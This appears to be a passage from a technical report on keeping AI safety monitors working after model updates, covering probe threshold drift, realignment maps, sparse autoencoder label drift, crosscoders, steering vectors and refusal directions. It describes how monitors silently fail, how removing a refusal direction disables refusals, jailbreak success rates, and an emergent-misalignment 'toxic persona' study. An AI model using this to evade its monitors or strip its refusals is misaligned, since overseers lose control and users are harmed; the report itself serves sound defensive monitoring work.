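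Live traffic is plentiful, but it contains far fewer harmful prompts than the training set, so using it to standardise a probe's inputs can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a probe reads a single coordinate on which benign prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If half the training prompts are harmful, the training set has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so a raw threshold of 2.33, which 1% of benign prompts exceed, becomes (2.33 − 1.5)/1.8 = 0.46 after standardisation. Traffic with 1% harmful prompts has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1.04. If the team standardises with those numbers but keeps the threshold of 0.46, the probe flags any prompt with a raw value of at least 0.51. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 30%, even though the model hasn't changed.

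In Shire and Kim's tests, re-estimating from simulated traffic gave 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of the nine tests, this was worse than leaving the probe unchanged. Using a set of purely benign prompts caused the same problem.

A threshold chosen from traffic can also be wrong if the share of harmful prompts changes. One method finds the old threshold's rank among all recent scores and sets the new threshold at the same rank. This worked well when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts took up the top ranks and pushed the threshold too high. The false-positive rate fell to between 12 and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts.

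All of these repairs depend on their reference data, so the team should keep that data where only trusted people can change it.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If the ranking has suffered, the team can try realignment, which translates the successor's activations into the old model's coordinates and leaves the probe as it was. Duan writes the repaired probe as

h(Aφ′(p)),

where φ′(p) is the successor's activation for a prompt p, A is a matrix and h is the frozen probe. To find A, the team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and makes Aφ′(p) as close as it can to the old activation φ(p). It therefore has to keep the old model, or save its activations before retiring it.

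For the quarter turn in the first section, the right map sends (u, v) to (v, −u). It moves the harmful prompt from (−1, 3) back to (3, 1) and the benign one from (2, 0) back to (0, −2), so the old probe again returns 3 and 0. With a linear probe, the team can replace the weights w with Aᵀw, because w·(Aφ′) equals (Aᵀw)·φ′, so the map adds no computation when the model is running.

Shire and Kim fitted the map in two ways. Ridge regression chooses the A that minimises

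Σ‖Aφ′(p) − φ(p)‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where the sum runs over the prompts, after subtracting each model's average activation. The first term measures how far the mapped activations are from the old ones, and the second is a penalty on large entries in A. The penalty matters because a map between activations of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million entries, while 1,000 prompts supply only 4.1 million numbers to fit. Without it, many different maps would fit the prompts perfectly and could do badly on new ones.

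Orthogonal Procrustes minimises only the first term and considers only rotations and reflections, which are the matrices with AᵀA = I. These maps preserve lengths and angles, so they can undo a rotation of the coordinate system but not stretching along some directions.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. In 105, the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for repair was fairly low: a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The two probes that needed repair most often recovered much more than the standard required. The personal-data probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and the best maps brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The probe for harmful requests also returned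 to its old level.

### Why the probes had drifted and the signal had not disappeared

Duan's newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggested that the fine-tunes had moved the signal without erasing it. Realignment supports the same conclusion. The map is fitted without labels for which prompts are harmful, so that distinction must already be present in the successor's activations. Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of old and new activations. Both made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing old and new activations from the same prompt.

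Other studies suggest that post-training often makes such signals easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), new probes for true statements made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, regardless of the number of training labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes fitted at different stages of Olmo's training. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It was at least 0.998 among the three post-trained stages, but only 0.72 between those stages and the base model for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this gap, because Varshney found that two estimates of the same direction in a different model, made from separate prompts, had a cosine between 0.978 and 0.994. The pattern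 also fits Shire and Kim's finding that the late stages of post-training barely move a probe's threshold.

A model may stop behaving safely even if the signal a probe reads survives. Varshney cites work by Kadadekar in which four-bit quantization reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points, although quantization barely affects probes.

### Why a realigned probe still needs a new threshold

Duan counted 111 repairs as successes based on AUC, which doesn't measure how many benign prompts the repaired probes would flag at their old thresholds. Shire and Kim measured this in 27 cases: nine updates from base models, nine later updates (mostly of chat models) and nine LoRA fine-tunes. They fitted each map on stored benign prompts and kept the old threshold. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With Procrustes, it missed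 by that much in six of the updates from base models, four of the later updates and three of the LoRA fine-tunes.

The ridge penalty might be part of the cause, because it pulls the mapped activations towards their average and so squeezes the scores together. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Their experiment also couldn't test how well the maps restore a damaged ranking, because none of their probes had lost enough AUC to need it.

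The two studies are therefore compatible, because realignment repairs the ranking and setting a new threshold repairs the false-positive rate. A team that realigns a probe should then set a new threshold.

### Refitting, and when it needs new labels

Whether refitting a probe requires new labels, the usual reason it is called expensive, depends on what the probe monitors. If it detects harmful requests, the labels describe the prompts, so a team that kept its training set can run the same prompts through the successor and reuse the labels. The team then has to choose a layer and a regularization penalty, and validate the new probe.

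A probe that judges the model's answers is harder to refit than one that judges the prompt, because the successor writes different answers and someone has to label them again. Realignment is most attractive for these probes because it needs no labels. Probes on the answer may also be more fragile. In 12 cells where Duan compared them with probes on the prompt, the AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the answer and 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

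A team could also design its probes to need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. The probe takes these angles as input instead of the raw activation. Rotating the whole coordinate system leaves every angle unchanged, so after an update the team only has to run the anchors through the successor. On an unchanged model, anchored probes were slightly less accurate at detecting unsafe answers, with AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two datasets, against 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary probes. They also lost less AUC after fine-tuning. But the angles change when an update adds the same shift to every activation, so the team still has to check the threshold.

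### Choosing which probes to recheck first

Duan's predictor of lost AUC, from the previous section, can help a team decide where to start. Its inputs are the layer, the kind of update, the probe's old accuracy, the property the probe detects and some measures of the old activations, such as the distance between the average positive and average negative example. Standard methods such as random forests learn from other updates how these inputs relate to the lost AUC. Predictions based only on simple descriptions, such as the layer and the kind of update, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes. Adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.70.

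In Duan's data, rechecking only the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing cells by a table of past averages or at random. Random choice would catch about 30% of the big drops.

This is a large gain, but many teams won't need it. One pass through the successor produces the activations at every layer, so probes tested on the same prompts can share most of the compute for a check. The predictor should be more useful when each check requires people to label new answers. It also predicts only the AUC, so it can't detect a threshold that has drifted.

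### A decision procedure

1. Before retiring the old model, save its activations on a set of trusted prompts, along with the prompts themselves.
2. Run the stored prompts through the successor. Compute the AUC, the false-positive rate and the detection rate for each type of harm.
3. If the AUC has held up and only the false-positive rate has moved, re-set the threshold.
4. If the AUC has fallen and the old labels still apply, refit the probe. If the answers would need new labels, try realignment first and refit only if the AUC is still too low.
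5. After realigning or refitting, set the threshold again, using benign prompts that played no part in the repair.
6. Measure detection on labelled harmful prompts before turning the probe back on. If a refitted probe still does badly, try other layers, and if none of them works, replace the probe with another kind of monitor.

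## Sparse autoencoders and the labels on their features

A probe detects one property, and a team can check it with a few hundred labelled prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have thousands to millions of features, each with its own label, and no team keeps test prompts for all of them. The team therefore has to decide how far to trust the old labels on the successor model without checking each one.

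For an activation x, the encoder and decoder of an SAE compute

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z holds one number per feature, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the resulting approximation of x. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while limiting how many features are active at once. Afterwards, people or a language model label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

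An SAE trained on one model can fail on its successor in three ways. Its reconstruction x̂ may no longer be close to the activation x. A feature may stop activating on the text its label describes. And a conclusion about a feature, such as "this feature makes the model refuse", may stop being true even if the feature still activates on the same text. Most published tests measure reconstruction, because doing so requires no labels.

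### Reconstruction after chat training

There are two common measures of reconstruction. The variance explained is 1 minus the SAE's squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. The loss recovered depends on how well the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. If L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with x̂, and L₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero, then

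loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L).

In 2024, researchers used both measures on three small open chat models, comparing an SAE trained on each chat model with one trained on its base model. These figures leave out the small share of tokens with extremely large activations.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Loss added | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
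| Mistral-7B | base | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | base | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | chat | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% | 60 |

On Mistral, the base SAE recovered nearly as much of the loss as the chat SAE, but an SAE can score high on this measure and still raise the loss a lot. Setting the activation to zero raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an SAE that added 0.87 to the loss would still score 90%. The base SAE's squared error was 26% larger than the chat SAE's. On Qwen, one SAE recovers more of the loss, but the other has the lower squared error.

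Transfer failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, where the variance explained was negative, meaning that the SAE did worse than always guessing the average. The researchers attributed the failure to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights, so a shared lineage does not guarantee that an SAE will transfer.

SAEs trained on the base model transferred much better to the chat model in the next generation of Gemma. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 and released publicly. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model write 1,024 responses, and compared base and chat SAEs on the resulting activations. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs, but fell further behind on variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training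 mostly reweights old features and also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing those new features would worsen the base SAEs' reconstructions without raising the loss much.

Narrower fine-tunes gave equally mixed results in another 2024 experiment. An SAE trained on the base Mistral-7B explained 68% of the variance on that model and 58% on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, while the loss it added rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. For Gemma v1 2B, the loss added by the base SAE rose from 0.51 to 4.21 on a version trained for chat and then Python. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. A team could measure this similarity as an early warning that an SAE may transfer poorly, but two cases are too few to establish a cut-off.

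Compressing a model seems to do little harm to its SAEs, as Duan also found for probes. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, deleted half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On the compressed models, the original SAEs performed only slightly worse than new ones trained from scratch.

A few tokens can distort all these measurements. In Mistral's chat model, about 0.2% of tokens, mostly the first token of a text and line breaks, have far larger activations than the rest. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350, so they accounted for more than 99% of it. Developers also exclude different tokens from training: according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope excludes start, end and padding tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen-Scope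 filters out activations above an unspecified threshold. A team should first test an old SAE on the kinds of token it was trained on, then separately on any others the team needs.

### Why the labels can be wrong when the reconstruction is good

*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of what happens to individual features. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and applied them to the chat versions. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which exactly 100 were active per token.

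Moving from web text to chat conversations, while still using the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, for a total of 7 to 8%. More than half of the increase would therefore have occurred without changing the model. For the Qwen2.5 SAEs, unexplained variance increased very little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included many conversations.

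Galichin and colleagues then ran the same web text through both versions of each model and picked out the tokens whose activations in the two versions had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. The base SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations for these tokens reasonably well, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

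The SAEs did this with largely different features. For each token, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 18 at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

The numbers probably overstate the change somewhat. The overlap counts a barely active feature as much as a dominant one, and when an SAE always keeps the top 100, even a small shift can swap the features near the cut-off. The measurement also covers only the tokens that changed most. In the experiment with the mathematics version of Mistral, which compared about 1,000 features on ordinary text, a given feature's activations in the two models had an average correlation of 0.96. So after a mild fine-tune, most features may keep their meaning on most text and change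 it on a minority of tokens. Those tokens might well come from the requests a safety team cares about, since chat training aims to change how the model responds to them.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly even when its feature labels are misleading, as a hypothetical dictionary with two features shows. Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and the label "legal warnings", and feature B has the direction (0, 1) and the label "weapons". In the base model, a request for bomb-making instructions has the activation (0, 3), which the SAE reconstructs as 3 times B. After chat training, the same request has the activation (2.5, 1), which the SAE reconstructs exactly as 2.5 times A plus B. But an alarm set to go off when B reaches 2 no longer goes off for this request, and anyone reading the labels would think the text was mainly about legal warnings.

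A label is a claim about which text activates one particular direction. Fine-tuning can change which text activates that direction without making the reconstruction worse, because reconstruction requires only that some small set of directions adds up to the activation. This is easier with a large dictionary, since an SAE with 65,536 directions for activations of a few thousand numbers has many ways to approximate a new activation.

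### Refusals in Gemma 2

Galichin and colleagues tested refusal, a safety behaviour, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. This direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

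Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more strongly they activated on harmful instructions, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then combined each set of 64 into the closest approximation of the refusal direction and removed it from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful prompts. Removing the approximation built from features chosen in the chat model cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true refusal direction. Removing the one built from features chosen in the base model cut it only to about 70%.

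A team that had looked for "harm features" in the base model would therefore have kept the wrong list. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the base model has no chat template, so Galichin and colleagues had to read its activations at a different kind of token. The result covers only one layer of one small model.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses existing features without needing to create new ones. Their experiment supports the claim of reuse better than the claim that no new features are needed. The best approximation from 64 chat-selected features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of its squared length unexplained. The rest could be many weaker old features, or something new that an SAE trained on the base model has no direction for.

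### Comparing two models directly

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so it can contain features that only one of them uses. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each piece of text, the encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single strength f_j for each feature j. The decoder has two directions per feature, one for each model:

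ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b_base,

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b_chat.

If a feature's base direction shrinks to almost zero while its chat direction stays long, the feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations. Minder and colleagues call such features chat-only. A team could read these first instead of going through the whole dictionary again.

The first crosscoders produced many false chat-only features because of how researchers trained them. Training included a penalty proportional to the lengths of both directions (an L1 penalty), which could shrink the base model's direction to zero even when that model used the concept weakly. A crosscoder could also represent one concept with different features in the two models, which made the chat model's version look new.

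To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues tested whether the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder had labelled chat-only also helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of them did. Training with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and has no penalty on length, nearly eliminated the errors. The chat-only features from this method included several for different reasons to refuse, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of its chat-only features activated mainly on the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation.

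Minder and colleagues also checked whether these features affected behaviour. They added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 features that looked most specific to chat into two halves. For the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. A crosscoder can therefore give a team a good list of features to examine, but that list will not cover everything that has changed.

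These results don't settle whether chat training creates new concepts. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different places. The answer makes little difference to a team that maintains labels, since it needs to write a new label in either case.

There is a cheaper comparison that needs only the old SAE. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it at OpenAI to study why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave maliciously in general. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the post-trained model, before and after the bad fine-tuning. They then:

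1. ran 44 test prompts through both versions and computed how much each feature's average activation had changed;
2. kept the 1,000 features that had increased most;
3. added each feature's direction to the model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers, which left 10 features with strong effects;
4. worked out what these 10 features represented by reading the text that activated them, including chat conversations.

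The strongest feature activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Its change in activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

This is the best public evidence that an old SAE can be useful on a large commercial model, but the fine-tuning between the two versions was brief. Wang and colleagues warn that longer post-training might require crosscoders. They used the SAE to find candidate features, then checked the effect and meaning of each one on the models they were studying, so their method didn't depend on the old labels being right.

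### Retraining produces a different dictionary

Training a new SAE on the successor should restore the reconstruction, but it won't bring back the old features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed used to set the initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

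Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair up the features of the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature.

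The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added features to the SAEs and rose as they trained them longer. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, and found that a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, and removing them damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often represented superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

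Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. But each SAE divided that region differently. There may be no single correct set of features for the region, just as many different pairs of axes can describe the same position on a map.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models and larger dictionaries, so the overlap for SAEs on a modern assistant would probably be below 75%.

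Suppose a team trains a new SAE on the successor and finds no match for its old "requests for malware" feature. The model may have changed, or the new SAE may just have divided the same information differently. The team can estimate how likely the second explanation is by training several SAEs with different seeds on the old model. If the feature appears in all of them and in none of several SAEs trained on the successor, the model has probably changed.

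### Continuing from the old SAE, and what training costs

Continuing to train the old SAE on the successor's activations avoids much of this problem, because the features start from their old directions. In the 2024 Mistral experiment, the base SAE explained 65.4% of the variance after 5 million tokens of extra training on the chat model, compared with 69.4% for a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. These figures include the tokens with very large activations, on which the base SAE had failed.

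Google DeepMind adopted this approach for its next release, *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started each SAE for a chat version of Gemma 3 from the corresponding base SAE and fine-tuned it on the chat model's responses to real user prompts. They report that this sped up training and allowed direct comparisons between the base and chat SAEs. The old labels still need checking, because fine-tuning can change both a feature's direction and when it activates.

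Developers differ in which version of a model they train SAEs on. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models. For six of them, the SAEs were trained only on the base version, and for Qwen3.5-27B they were trained on the instruction-tuned version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that people deploy those. A team that downloads an SAE should therefore check which version it was trained on, because the labels on a base SAE may have been out of date for the chat model from the start.

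Published compute and storage requirements vary greatly with the number of SAEs. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

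Training a single SAE takes far less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch for a 131,000-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds. With 4,096 tokens per batch, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 million batches, or roughly one day. This excludes the compute needed to run Gemma and produce the activations, which take up about 100 tebibytes for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. A team that monitors one layer could probably retrain its SAE after every major release. Reading and labelling the new features, and repeating the experiments that relied on the old ones, may well take more resources than the training.

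### Tests before trusting an old dictionary

Reconstruction is the easiest thing to test. The team runs the same text through the old model and the successor, and compares the variance explained and the loss added. It should do this separately for web text and real conversations, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a change in text for an effect of the new model. It also helps to count the active features per token. On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE had 39 active features per token on the base model and 219 on the chat model, a clear sign that it no longer fitted. If reconstruction is poor, the team can continue training the SAE on the successor or try a learned map between the two models, which a later section covers.

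The team next tests the labels, starting with those of the features that an alarm or a report relies on. It collects new passages that activate each feature in the successor, mixes them with an equal number that do not, and asks a person or a language model to tell them apart using only the old label. Guessing would score 50%. Paulo and Belrose report an average score of only 72% even on the model that an SAE came from, so the team compares each label's score on the successor with its score on the old model. Asking a language model for a new label and checking that it sounds sensible is not enough, because Heap and colleagues, as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs produced plausible labels even for models with random weights.

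Testing only the features already in use would miss old features that have taken on a new role. To find them, the team can run its stored safety prompts through both models and rank all features by their change in average activation, as Wang and colleagues did. The features at the top of the list should be relabeled first.

The team needs to repeat the original experiment on the successor to confirm any conclusion about cause and effect. For example, if it believed that switching off a certain feature stopped the old model from refusing, it should switch the feature off in the successor and count the refusals again.

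Negative results, such as finding no feature for deceiving the user, are the hardest to carry over to a successor. The old SAE has no direction for a concept that first appeared in the successor's training, and a new SAE might omit it because of its random seed. A crosscoder is more likely to find the concept, but it also misses much of the difference between two models. Failing to find a feature in any of these dictionaries is weak evidence that the successor lacks the concept.

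## Steering vectors and weight differences

Steering vectors and weight differences (changes that a team adds to a model's weights) change what the model does, so if either goes stale, users may notice a difference in the assistant's answers. A stale probe or SAE gives wrong readings but doesn't affect the model's behavior. Nearly all the evidence below comes from open models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, and it covers successors that share, or very probably share, a lineage with the old model.

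### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual method is the one behind the refusal direction in the previous section. The team picks a layer and subtracts the average activations for two sets of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that does not:

v = average with the behaviour − average without it.

While the model generates text, the team adds the vector to the activation h at that layer, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs, because a vector from a single pair is noisy. A team can also train the vector, starting from zero and keeping the model's weights fixed.

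In the two-number example from the first section, the harmful prompt was at (3, 1) and the benign one at (0, −2), so the vector is (3, 3). Adding it to the benign prompt gives (3, 1), the activation of the harmful prompt. Whether the model then refuses depends on its later layers.

### Why a vector can fail when a probe still works

A probe works only if the two kinds of prompt differ along its direction. A steering vector also requires the later layers to respond to that direction as they did before. Suppose a later neuron multiplies the first number by a weight of 1 and triggers a refusal when the result is above 2. The steered benign prompt gives it 3, so the old model refuses. If fine-tuning halves the weight, the neuron gets only 1.5, and the successor answers. The activations at the probe's layer haven't changed, so the old probe would still pass every check. Raising the steering strength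 to 1.5 would restore the refusal by giving the neuron 2.25.

Steering may also push activations well outside their normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors for changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and for translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical change in activations when the prompt itself conveyed the task. Vectors scaled to the length of that change did very little. The researchers chose settings where steering worked strongly, so these ratios may not be typical. But fine-tuning data would rarely produce such extreme activations, so there is little reason to expect training to preserve the model's response to them.

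### Transfer among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models

The most direct test of reuse comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve mathematics, then moved each model's vectors into its relatives. They report the gain as

(score with the other model's vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none).

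A model's own vectors therefore score 1, and a negative number means that the borrowed vectors did harm.

| Model receiving the vectors | From the base model | From the chat model | From the maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
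| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1 | 0.28 | no such model |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0.74 | 1 | no such model |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, but the median gain was about a third of the gain from the model's own vectors. In all three groups, the base model's vectors worked better in the chat model than the chat model's vectors did in the base model. Transfers between the chat and maths models did worst, and at 7 billion parameters the maths model's vectors made the chat model worse at maths. These last results matter to a lab that redoes its post-training, because it also moves its tools between models trained from the same base.

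Better maths scores are weak evidence about safety behaviour. Part of the gain was superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the gain. Refusal is harder to steer, because the vector should change the answers to harmful requests but not to other requests. Post-training also targets refusals directly, so it may disturb them more than it disturbs maths.

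### Persona vectors and refusal directions

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested traits more closely related to safety. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, averaged over the model's own answers after a judge model filters out those that don't show the trait. The researchers made vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and added them to the finished chat model.

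Even vectors from very early in pretraining worked, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. On Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. All these tests pushed the model towards a trait. A safety team would usually want to push it away from one, and these results don't guarantee that this would work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests 53 traits on two models but leaves open how well persona vectors survive fine-tuning.

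The most relevant test for a safety team used steering to repair a damaged successor. Fine-tuning a chat model for medicine, law or finance can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the training data is harmless. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and built it into the weights of five such fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The edit changes a layer's output h to

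h + α(r·Πh)r,

where Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. The push is therefore strong on harmful prompts and close to zero on most others.

On the medical Llama model, they compared the old direction with a new one extracted from the fine-tune, using a simpler edit without Π. They tried each direction at the layer where refusal was easiest to extract in the old model and at the corresponding layer in the fine-tune. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded this often:

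| Direction | At the old model's layer | At the fine-tune's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 4% |
| New | 27% | 25% |

Without any edit, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The old direction was still useful, but the best place to apply it had changed. It even worked better than the new direction, so remaking a vector on the successor isn't always an improvement. However, this result comes from one attack on one model.

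With the full method, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 6% on three of the fine-tunes. On the Llama law and finance models, it fell only from 66% to 43% and from 62% to 47%, respectively. False refusals of ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Adding a refusal vector to the activations in the usual way raised false refusals by 89 to 99 points, which would make the assistant useless. Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the strength separately for each model.

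A lab can also build steering into a model's weights before training it further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues did this with a direction for short answers in five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026). After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29%, and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, every model kept nearly all of it. A second edit, which affected refusals, lost an average of 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning, where some training examples opposed it. Yet training had reversed less than 1% of any edit in the weights, so a team can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights.

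### Adding old fine-tuning to a new base

A steering vector changes activations at one or more layers, but a team can also try to reuse everything that fine-tuning did. It subtracts the old base model's weights from those of its tuned version, and adds the result to a new base of the same shape:

new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base).

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight is 0.47 in the new base, the team adds the 0.03 difference to get 0.50, which takes no training.

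In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the difference in weights between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 3.1 chat | 3.0 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
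| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
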